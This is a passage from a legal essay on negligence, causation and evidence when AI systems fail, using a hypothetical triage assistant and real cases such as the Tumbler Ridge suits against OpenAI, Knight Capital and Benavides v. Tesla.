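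The patients could base their case on any precaution that would have worked, not just this audit, and their lawyers would look for the cheapest. Auditing 50 calls a day would cost €6,000 and raise the alarm about two days later on average than this audit. It would be worth the money if the chance of a fault exceeds about 0.2%. Auditing the other 150 calls would cost another €18,000 and prevent about one more injury if there were a fault, so it is worth adding only if that chance exceeds about 15%. A court could therefore reasonably find the hospital group careless for auditing nothing, but not for auditing 50 calls a day. The software firm's chart of urgent ratings would cost less than either audit.

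P is the hard number to estimate because it is the probability as it looked before the update, and the court already knows what happened afterwards. Htin warns that courts may infer carelessness from the accident itself. He thinks the danger is greater with AI because, when nobody can explain how the system failed, it is hard to say what a sensible person could have foreseen. The firm might reply that the lab's last 20 updates did no harm, but that is weak evidence. Even if one update in ten were harmful, there would be a 12% chance of 20 harmless ones in a row.

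Htin also describes cases in which the formula gives no useful answer. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours that no doctor can see, the burden of having a doctor check each result is practically infinite. Triage is easier to check, because a nurse can hear a caller mention chest pain.

A precaution also has to work. Htin cites the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin argues that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, so a company that relies on a human watcher gains very little safety. A nurse who sat watching ratings scroll past would probably miss the fault too. The audit has a better chance of catching it because she must rate each call herself.

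Judges usually ask juries what a reasonable person would have done, and rarely ask them to calculate anything. English courts weigh the same considerations without a formula. The numbers are still useful, because a firm that argues monitoring was too expensive has to explain why €24,000 was too much.

### When nobody else looks either

The software firm could call an expert to testify that its competitors don't audit calls. Hand rejected that kind of excuse in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios. He accepted that common practice in a trade is usually careful enough. But he wrote that courts have the last word, because some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard" doesn't excuse omitting them.

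The facts made this easier to say than it would be in many AI cases. Radios were cheap and reasonably reliable. Other tugs on the same coast had heard the forecast and taken shelter, so the court could see how a radio would have helped. The patients would want similar evidence, such as another hospital that used the same assistant, audited its calls and switched back within a week. Without it, they would depend on calculations like the one above, and the firm's expert would dispute the inputs.

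### The flagged account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She killed five children and an education assistant at the local secondary school, then killed herself. WTOP reports that another 25 people were injured.

OpenAI had reviewed the shooter's ChatGPT account before the attack. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The company closed the account but did not call the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the shooting, it discovered that she had used a second account, although it had a system for catching banned users who return.

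O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. Global News asked when the change took effect, but OpenAI did not answer. If the change came before February, the company could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already closed for violence.

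Ministers had summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa that week and threatened to legislate if the company did not improve quickly, according to The Star's *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026). In March, the parents of a wounded girl sued the company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and families filed seven suits in a US federal court in California. Another 30 suits followed in September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit later that month.

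The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about what happened inside the company. The allegations below come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI's replies come from its November court filing and a statement by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

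| Disputed point | The plaintiffs allege | OpenAI replies |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers concluded | The threat was credible, and they recommended telling the police | The case fell below the company's threshold |
| Who decided | Leaders overruled the safety team, and the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief | Lehane was not involved, and the investigators do not report to him |
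| Why | To protect the company's reputation | "Political" and "public relations" factors played no part |
| What the chats showed | "Gun violence activity and attack planning" | None of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school |

Even if every allegation is true, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI had a legal duty to act. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public but did not require it to. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported dozens of motions to dismiss in September. By November, OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss 41 suits. It argues that it had no duty to alert the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot. It also argues that product liability doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a "dynamic online service"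 and not a product.

District judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs on 3 December but has not ruled on liability. In her order, she called ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems "a central issue", so the suits concern the chatbot's answers as well as OpenAI's failure to alert the authorities. She also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting disclosure of users' messages, applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI would therefore find it harder to argue that the Act prevented it from disclosing the messages in June 2025. Even where the Act applies, it lets companies disclose messages to the authorities in an emergency that threatens someone's life.

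As of 5 December, no ruling on the motions to dismiss had been reported. On 17 December, Corley is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia.

### Therapists, chatbots and the duty to protect

On 29 October, Mark Stacey, the husband of one of the victims, asked the court to treat OpenAI somewhat as California treats therapists. That rule comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student, had told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. The police did so, but they decided he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned her or her parents, and he killed her about two months later.

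American law generally doesn't oblige anyone to stop another person from committing a crime. California's supreme court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with patients. If a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person.

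*OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company rejects the comparison to a therapist. OpenAI has no licence to practise psychotherapy, but that does not fully answer Stacey, who needs only a relationship similar enough to the one between therapist and patient. People do tell chatbots things they would tell a therapist, and OpenAI can read the conversations and close the account. But it has hundreds of millions of users and does not meet them in person.

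The lack of a named target is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one, and he did. The same supreme court found no duty to warn, because he had threatened no identifiable victim. A later Californian statute limits therapists' liability in a similar way. These rules support OpenAI's point that no message mentioned the school. The plaintiffs could reply that, unlike a warning to parents, a call to the police doesn't require a named victim, since officers can visit the person who made the threats.

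One judge in *Tarasoff* dissented because he feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists who might report them. Chatbots raise the same worry on a much larger scale. Suppose a service has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning violence. A scan that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else would find 450 planners and about 50,000 harmless users. If the service reported them all to the police, it would report more than 100 harmless users for each planner.

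Human reviewers are there to screen out those false reports. If the reviewers in June 2025 did recommend a referral, the burden of acting was one phone call and one user's privacy, rather than 50,000 false reports, weighed against the possible loss of several lives. The dispute about what the reviewers concluded therefore matters more to the claim of carelessness than the dispute about Lehane.

British Columbia alleges that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", a claim about causation that needs its own proof. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist called the police, but Tatiana Tarasoff was still killed.

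### Ninety-seven emails

Sometimes a warning reaches a company and nobody reads it. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new software for routing share orders, which a technician had copied to only seven of its eight servers. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was an old function still present on the eighth server. Staff did not normally read these messages as they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server sent millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

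The US Securities and Exchange Commission later fined the firm $12 million. The agency acknowledged that nobody had designed the emails as alerts, but treated them as a chance to find the fault before the market opened. Once trading went wrong, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which increased the losses.

Knight's failure was somewhere between not looking and not acting. The firm had the information in emails to its staff, but no employee had the job of reading them. A company can hardly plead ignorance of messages sent to its own staff, but leaving an email unread is not the same as deciding to accept a risk.

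The value of monitoring therefore depends on the response. The calculation for the nurses' audit assumed that staff took three days to act on the alarm. If the alarm went to a shared mailbox that somebody opened 30 days later, the audit would still cost €24,000 but avert about 15 injuries instead of 33.

The engineer with the chart is in a worse position than Knight's staff because she understood what she saw. At the end of the first week, about 32 of the extra injuries are still to come, a loss of €3.2 million at the same price per injury. Suppose handing the calls back to people for a day while someone investigates costs €2,000. Even if she thought there was only a 1% chance that the chart showed a real fault, the expected loss would be €32,000, 16 times the cost of the precaution, which therefore easily passes Hand's test.

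Knowledge can also increase the compensation. Californian courts can award punitive damages against a defendant who consciously disregarded other people's safety, and British Columbia is asking for them. A firm that never looked is a less obvious target, unless it chose not to look because it feared what it would find. I see little moral difference between the engineer who ignored the chart and a manager who cancelled it out of that fear.

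### Whether the law rewards not looking

OpenAI also faces suits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*), and it renewed its request for dismissal in late November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). This defense is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's own staff had read some of the chats. A rival comparing the two might conclude that scanning conversations for violence had only given the plaintiffs evidence.

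The triage example shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a firm that audits its calls counts as careful and owes nothing, while a firm that doesn't must pay for all 36 extra injuries, or €3.6 million. The audit then saves the firm money if the chance of a fault is above about 0.7%, roughly the level at which Hand's formula requires it. But if the firm expects to defeat nine in ten claims by pleading ignorance, its expected bill after a fault falls to €360,000, and the audit saves money only if the chance of a fault is above 6.7%. A firm that considers only its own costs would therefore skip many audits that patients need.

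Ignorance also makes lawsuits less likely, because a patient who never learns about the update has no reason to blame it. The April suits allege that the Tumbler Ridge victims found out about the flagged account only because OpenAI employees told The Wall Street Journal.

Negligence law has long treated people as knowing what they would have found in a reasonable inspection, a rule called constructive knowledge. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a customer in California slipped on a puddle of milk, and nobody could say how long it had been there. The state's supreme court held that if a shop has not inspected the floor within a reasonable time, a jury may infer that the spill was there long enough for staff to find it. By the same reasoning, 60 days without a check would count against the hospital group and the software firm.

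Constructive knowledge applies only to someone who had a duty to inspect. Shopkeepers clearly have that duty, but courts have yet to settle whether a model developer has any duty to monitor. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger argument about the user's second account, because OpenAI had already banned her for violence and so had a specific reason to look for her. According to British Columbia's complaint, it also held her name, email and IP addresses for both accounts.

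Wilful blindness covers people who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who hears that the triage assistant is missing strokes and orders the team to stop charting its ratings would probably meet this test. The doctrine would not cover a company that suspected nothing and never built a chart. It matters most for claims that require actual knowledge, as aiding and abetting generally does in California. In an ordinary negligence claim, the patients need to show only that the firm should have known.

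A statute can remove the excuse of not knowing by requiring companies to monitor their systems. Under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, a provider that collects no data on a high-risk system breaks the law even if nobody is hurt, but because of grace periods, the duty binds almost nobody yet. Htin proposes a shared database of AI failures, which would stop developers from defending themselves by saying they had not read about a known fault. He also expects insurers to charge more to firms that skip cheap precautions, so ignorance would cost them money even before an accident.

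Another approach is to give firms credit for monitoring their systems. Mukherjee and Chang cite the law professor Jennifer Arlen, who argues that companies' criminal liability should depend on how much they invest in monitoring and policing themselves. In a civil case, that could mean a firm has met its duty if it checks its system and acts promptly on what it finds, even if some people are injured first. This rule is already built into the triage calculation, in which the careful firm does not pay for the first three injuries.

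American law already gives careful companies some protection. Someone who volunteers for a safety task and does it badly is generally liable to third parties only in limited circumstances, such as when the attempt increased the danger or people relied on it. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI was scanning chats for violence, so no one there could have relied on it. The plaintiffs therefore need some other basis for a duty, and the scanning alone should not be enough.

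The claim that the law rewards not looking is mostly wrong for the hospital group and the software firm, because patients can argue that both should have checked. The claim is more plausible for a general-purpose developer, though much depends on how the two shooting cases end. If the California court held that flagging an account created a duty, and the Florida court held that a company that flagged nothing had no duty, developers would have a reason to scan less.

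The order one family wants in the Tumbler Ridge litigation could have a similar effect. Maya Gebala's suit asks the court to make OpenAI alert the police whenever its systems identify someone who poses a "real-world risk of violence". OpenAI could send fewer alerts by lowering the sensitivity of those systems, which it controls. O'Leary promised that the company would periodically reassess the thresholds, but a court that granted the order would have reason to let someone outside OpenAI check them too.

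## Causation and missing records

Even if a court finds that the hospital group was careless because it never audited the triage assistant's ratings, a patient whose stroke went untreated must still show that this carelessness caused her injury. In England and the United States, the usual test is whether she would have escaped the injury but for the breach. When the breach is a failure to act, the court must work out what would have happened if the defendant had acted.

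A patient can fail this test even if the carelessness was blatant. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), three night watchmen went to a London hospital because they were vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not examine them and sent word that they should go home and see their own doctors. One died of arsenic poisoning a few hours later. The judge found the doctor negligent, but the man's widow lost because the hospital could not have identified the poison and given the antidote in time.

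For the triage assistant, the court would have to suppose that nurses audited 200 calls a day and that staff acted on their alarm. The fault would then have ended on about day 5 instead of day 60, and 33 of the 36 serious injuries from the update would not have happened.

The hospital group could dispute each step. It might say that its managers would have waited a month before acting on an alarm, although a court would probably assume that a careful hospital acts promptly. It might also say that a particular patient's stroke was too severe for prompt treatment to have helped. The example assumes that treatment would have helped every patient, but in a real case doctors would argue about each one.

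### Which patients an audit would have saved

The calculation gives the number of avoidable injuries but does not identify which patients suffered them. Forty-eight people were seriously injured, including 12 whose calls the assistant would have missed even without the update. If nobody recorded when the 48 phoned, the chance that monitoring would have prevented any one patient's injury is 33 in 48, or 69%.

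The date of the call changes that figure:

| Date of the call | Serious injuries | Avoidable with an audit | Chance for each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Days 6 to 60 | 44 | 33 | 75% |
| Unknown | 48 | 33 | 69% |

A patient who phoned on day 3 cannot blame the missing audit, because the fault would still have been there even if the audit had been done. For a patient whose case was missed on day 40, there is a 75% chance that the missing audit led to the miss, because the update caused 30 of that day's 40 misses and the other 10 would have happened with the old model too.

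English and American courts generally decide causation on the balance of probabilities, so a patient receives full compensation if she shows that care would more likely than not have saved her. Without dates, each of the 48 patients has a 69% probability that care would have saved her, so all of them meet this standard. At €100,000 each, the hospital group would pay €4.8 million for €3.3 million of avoidable harm. With dates, 44 patients meet the standard and the group would pay €4.4 million.

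The same rule can leave every patient without compensation. Suppose the update had raised the misses from 10 a day to 18. The audit would have taken longer to catch this smaller fault, ending it on about day 9. Of the 18 or so patients seriously injured after that, about eight would have been safe with an audit. Each of the 18 has only a 44% chance of being one of those eight, so all of their claims fail.

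English law does not compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor mistook a cancerous lump for a harmless one, and the delay cut the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected the claim by three votes to two. Some American states do compensate lost chances in medical cases.

Judges are also wary of using statistics about a population to prove what happened to one person. Several justices of the UK Supreme Court expressed this doubt in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an asbestos case. A triage patient with a 75% chance would therefore want evidence about her own call.

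### What the words of a call add

The woman with the tight chest has that evidence if the log contains the full text of her call. When the engineer re-ran the call, the old version of the model rated it as not urgent 4 times in 100, and the new version did so 70 times. If she phoned on day 40, an audit would have led to the old version being restored by then, and that version would very probably have put her through. Another caller might have described a vague dizziness that the old version missed 90 times in 100 and the new one 95 times, so an audit would probably not have helped him.

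English courts are likely to accept such tests as proof of causation because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks they may help, according to A&O Shearman.

If the engineer could sort all 44 patients from days 6 to 60 this way, the hospital group would pay for about 33 instead of 44 and save €1.1 million. With the smaller fault, the eight patients whom an audit would have saved could use a full log to prove it, and the group would owe them about €800,000 instead of nothing.

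A company cannot know before an accident whether its log will help or hurt its case. Afterwards, it may have a good idea, while its opponents may not know what the log contains or whether it exists. The rules on missing evidence therefore have to remove the company's incentive to get rid of the log.

### When the patient need not prove carelessness

A patient who sues the software firm under the European Union's new product liability directive does not have to prove that anyone should have monitored the assistant, so she does not have to prove that monitoring would have saved her. If the defect is the fault introduced by the update, the patients from day 3 and day 40 each have a 75% chance.

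No court has applied the directive yet. A correction in May 2026 moved its cut-off date from 9 to 8 December 2026.

Under Article 10, once the patient has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if the injury is of a kind typically consistent with such a defect. An untreated stroke is a typical result of a triage assistant that tells urgent callers to wait. The firm could rebut the presumption by showing that the old version would have missed the same call, but it would need the log to do so. Without the log, it would have little evidence against the presumption for any of the 48 patients, including the 12 who would have come to harm anyway.

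Under one of the defences in Article 11, a maker normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. The software firm could say that its assistant worked well on the day the hospital group bought it. But this defence fails if the defect comes from software within the maker's control, which includes updates the maker authorises or consents to. A firm that always asks the lab for its newest model has arguably consented to each replacement.

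The defence also fails if the product is defective because it lacked updates it needed to stay safe. This is the closest the directive comes to a duty to monitor, since a firm must notice a fault before it can correct it. The firm also cannot rely on its own ignorance, because the defence for undiscoverable defects does not cover a defect that an audit would have found in about two days.

The directive helps the patients less against the hospital group, because the group bought the assistant and is not its manufacturer. They would have to sue the group under national law, usually for negligence, and would again face the question of what an audit would have changed.

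### Records that a defendant has but does not produce

A log may also exist but be out of the patients' reach. Article 9 lets them obtain relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the court presumes a defect if the firm does not hand it over. The court may then also presume causation if the injury is typical of that defect, so a firm that hides the log could lose on both defect and causation.

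The court can also require evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if that is proportionate, so the firm might not satisfy the order by delivering 60,000 raw transcripts. The directive's recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, add that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. A chart of urgent ratings by model version would be such a document.

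American courts can impose a range of penalties on a party that disobeys an order to disclose evidence, up to deciding the case against it. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about a car crash, shows how reluctant courts are to use the harshest penalties.

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot driver assistance hit a parked car in Key Largo, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. After a crash, the car's computer sends Tesla a file of its data, which the company calls a snapshot. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video showing what the car's systems detected and commanded.

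The plaintiffs asked for the crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In 2024, it told the court that it had no more data to produce.

That August, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot, which showed what the car's cameras had detected before the crash, including the young woman. They also discovered that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla after the crash, so Tesla had held the file from the beginning. According to a Washington Post report in The Spokesman-Review, a hacker who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart thought it was obvious that the data was there.

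The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding the data and trying to delete it. They asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to enter judgment against the company, or at least to treat it as settled that Autopilot was defective. Tesla called its failure to produce the data a reasonable mistake, or negligent at worst. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* (US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 14 April 2025), Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but was not persuaded that it had withheld the data on purpose or tried to destroy it.

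She also saw little harm to the plaintiffs' case, because they had all the data three months before the trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the fees and costs connected with the snapshot and the video, and refused everything else.

A jury awarded $243 million against Tesla that summer. Tesla then asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that evidence about hidden or lost data had prejudiced the jury, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Bloom refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). On 9 November, Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported that Tesla was asking a federal appeals court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's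 recklessness.

Nobody knows how much the missing data influenced the jurors, though Tesla thought it mattered enough to complain about. The official penalty for a search that failed for more than a year was payment of expenses.

The plaintiffs were also lucky that the police held a computer with a second copy of the data, which the plaintiffs' own experts could open. Patients triaged by a phone assistant would have no such computer to examine. If the software firm searched its servers under the wrong identifier and reported that it had nothing, the patients could check this only against the lab's records, which the lab might already have deleted.

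The result can be different if a judge thinks the delay was deliberate. CleanTechnica (2025) describes a separate case in Florida state court in which Tesla handed over 123,000 pages of test documents in July 2025. The judge found that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded the relevant orders, which he had issued in September and November 2023, and granted sanctions.

English courts can order disclosure too, and judges can draw conclusions against a party that withholds evidence. The principle goes back to *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and the goldsmith refused to return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced the jewel. By analogy, a judge might assume that an undisclosed transcript contained a clear description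 of a stroke.

### Records that a defendant destroyed

American federal courts handle lost electronic records under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule applies when a party should have preserved information for current or expected litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the other side cannot get it elsewhere. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures no stronger than needed to repair the harm. The judge or jury can presume that the information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or the judge can decide the whole case against that party, only if it intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

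Timing matters a great deal under Rule 37(e). Suppose the software firm deletes transcripts after 30 days and the doctor notices the fault on day 60. The transcripts from the first 30 days are gone, but the firm did nothing wrong under the rule if it had no reason to expect a lawsuit before day 60. In *Matthew Enterprise, Inc. v. Chrysler Group LLC* (2016), the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that the duties to preserve data "do not demand perfection".

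From day 60, however, the firm should expect claims. If it leaves the deletion program running, it loses another day of transcripts from the fault period every night, and by day 90 none from that period are left. The patients might still struggle to show that the firm meant to destroy the transcripts, because forgetting to switch off a program is usually carelessness.

Judges sometimes infer intent. WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused former staff and a rival start-up, AllRide, of taking its trade secrets. AllRide left an automatic deletion function running during the lawsuit. According to Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020), the judge called the destruction "staggering" and thought it showed wilful disregard for the duty to preserve evidence. He struck out the defendants' answers to the claim, entered default against them and ordered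 them to pay WeRide's costs, because he thought lesser penalties would be futile.

According to the official notes to Rule 37(e), courts may consider a law that requires a company to keep logs, but such a law does not necessarily create a duty to keep them for a particular lawsuit. If the hospital group broke a rule to store logs for six months, patients in an American court would still have to show that the group should have expected their claims.

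Article 9 of the EU directive covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, which in the ordinary sense doesn't include a transcript the firm deleted last year. Read literally, the article favors a firm that destroys its log before anyone asks for it over a firm that keeps the log and refuses to hand it over. A court could avoid this by treating evidence as still at a party's disposal if the party deleted it to avoid disclosing it, but that would not cover routine deletion.

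National rules about destroyed evidence might fill the gap, but Article 3 forbids member states to keep rules that diverge from the directive, whether stricter or more lenient. A firm could argue that a national presumption against those who destroy evidence is a stricter rule on a subject that Article 10 already settles. The patients could answer that weighing a suspicious deletion is ordinary fact-finding, which the directive does not harmonise. The patients' argument seems better, since judges everywhere have to decide how far to believe the parties.

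### Records that nobody made: the American position

If the assistant never stored its ratings, nothing was lost, so Rule 37(e) does not apply. The patients need some other reason for the court to hold the missing ratings against the firm.

In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool, and nobody saw how it happened. State law required the motel either to have a lifeguard or to post a sign saying there was none, and it had done neither. The family could not prove that a lifeguard would have saved them. California's supreme court shifted the burden of proof, requiring the motel to prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. A lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the motel's breach had also deprived the family of evidence.

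A nurse who monitors the system by auditing calls can likewise end the fault, and her notes show when it began and which callers it affected. If a court applied the reasoning in *Haft* to the triage case, the hospital group would have to prove, for each patient, that an audit would not have helped. It could prove this for the four patients who phoned in the first five days, if someone else had recorded the dates, but it would have no evidence for the other 44.

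The analogy depends on two features of the pool case. The motel had broken a specific safety law, and no such California law requires a hospital to audit a phone assistant. There was also no other evidence, whereas the triage patients have medical records and their own memories of the call. A court could easily decide that they must rely on those.

### Records that nobody made: the European Union

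A firm does not breach Article 9 by failing to produce a log that was never made, because the log is not at its disposal. The duty to compile documents does not help a patient either, because there is nothing to compile. She could ask the firm to run new tests on the stored model, but it is unclear whether a court can order this as disclosure, and the tests would require the words of her call.

She might instead rely on another presumption in Article 10, under which a court presumes a defect if the product does not comply with mandatory safety requirements that are "intended to protect against the risk of the damage" she suffered. The AI Act's logging rule, once it applies, will be such a requirement if its purpose is to protect patients. The firm would argue that a log only records what happened, and that somebody else has to act to put a caller through to a doctor. The patient would reply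 that the Act requires logs so that people can spot situations in which the system presents a risk, and that a missed stroke is such a situation.

I think the patient has the better of this argument, but the wording of the presumption limits her. It applies when the product itself does not comply. An assistant that cannot record events breaks a requirement for the system, but one that records everything still complies if the firm deletes the logs, because the duty to keep them falls on the firm. The firm also has the duty to monitor performance after sale. So the presumption may cover a missing logging function but not deleted logs or a failure to monitor, although all of them leave the patient equally uninformed.

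A more promising provision covers claimants who face excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity". The words "in particular" allow for other reasons, such as a missing record. The patient must still show that the defect or the link is likely. She could use the hospital's records of emergency admissions, which might show that far more people arrived in a serious condition after phoning the switchboard than in previous months. If the court accepts this and presumes the defect or the link, the firm has to disprove it without a log.

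In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims of carelessness, such as those against the hospital group. It would have let courts order companies to disclose and preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume carelessness if a company disobeyed. If a defendant was at fault and its fault had probably influenced what the system did, the court would have presumed that the fault caused it.

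For deployers of high-risk systems, the relevant faults included failing to monitor the system according to its instructions. So if the instructions had required a daily audit and the hospital group had skipped it, the patients would have had a presumption on the point that the dates and percentages above are meant to settle. For providers, the proposal's list of relevant breaches included poor training data and inadequate accuracy, but not poor logging. But a defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the patient had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove her case, which would have rewarded companies for keeping good logs.

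The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against the hospital group therefore depend on national law, which can be stricter about medical records than about software. In Germany, if a doctor has not recorded an important measure that the patient's condition required, the court presumes the doctor did not take it. A similar presumption about audits would help prove that the hospital group was careless, but not that an audit would have saved anyone.

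### Records that nobody made: England

English law answers this more directly in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where the widow of a man who had worked on the company's ships claimed for his hearing loss. The company should have measured the noise on board but never did, so nobody could say how loud it had been. The Court of Appeal thought such a company was in a poor position to insist that the noise was not excessive. Mandagere sums up the principle that if the defendant's breach of duty made the claimant's case hard to prove, the court judges the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically.

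The taskforce would apply this to AI. It recognises that nobody may be able to establish what would otherwise have happened, because the evidence was destroyed, tampered with or never gathered. A court can then draw inferences against the party whose failure to record or keep information contributed to the uncertainty.

In the triage case, this could matter most for the smaller fault, where each patient has only a 44% chance based on the figures. Suppose a woman testifies that she plainly told the assistant that one side of her face had dropped, and the firm has no recording. A judge who treats her evidence benevolently may accept her account and infer that the old version, which rarely missed such obvious cases, would have put her through. Her testimony would then raise her chance above 50%.

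The principle helps only a patient who has some evidence for the judge to view benevolently, and a patient who cannot remember the call, or who died, may have none. In *Mackenzie v Alcoa* (2019), another case about hearing loss, the Court of Appeal made clear that a worker does not win automatically because the employer failed to measure noise. The principle also applies only if the defendant had a duty to make the record. An English hospital must keep medical records, but it is uncertain whether a software firm or a lab owes patients a duty to log calls. Without that duty, the patient has to prove the case without the log and without the benefit of the principle.

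The taskforce also mentions a more radical approach from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not identify which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce cites the case as proof that English law can make exceptions when a claimant cannot show how a loss happened.

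The failure to audit increased the risk, since callers faced four times the normal chance of a miss for 55 days. But *Fairchild* is a poor fit because the obstacle to proof in the triage case is a missing log, not the limits of science, and a full log would largely have removed it. A judge would probably find it more natural to apply *Keefe*. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) discuss the taskforce's treatment of causation, and the latter notes that the final statement covers "material contribution" in more detail than the draft. Under that doctrine, a breach need only have added to the harm, as when a worker breathes in dust from lawful and unlawful sources over many years, but the harm from one missed phone call doesn't build up in this way.

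Lawyers who represent injured people are less confident than the taskforce. APIL, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, objected that courts might not treat AI like other areas where evidence is hard to find. A claimant may have very little to show that an AI system caused the harm, and a law firm that takes the case runs a very large risk. Many such claimants would not find a lawyer. The objection is serious because a flexible doctrine helps only people who get to court. A triage patient with a €100,000 claim, no log and a 44% chance would be an unattractive client, however a judge might eventually weigh her testimony.

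The Law Commission's consultation of October 2026 proposes legislation that would address part of this problem. It would extend strict liability to software and introduce a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The Commission notes that claimants under the present Act may have significant difficulty proving defect and causation, especially in complex technical cases. Because the proposals concern product liability, they would help patients with claims against the software firm and perhaps the lab, but not against a hospital group whose only fault was failing to audit.

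One form of risk-sharing is to pay each claimant in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the injury. The House of Lords did something similar in *Barker v Corus* (2006), when it held that an employer liable under *Fairchild* should pay only for its share of the risk. Parliament soon reversed that for mesothelioma, allowing sufferers to recover in full from any one liable employer.

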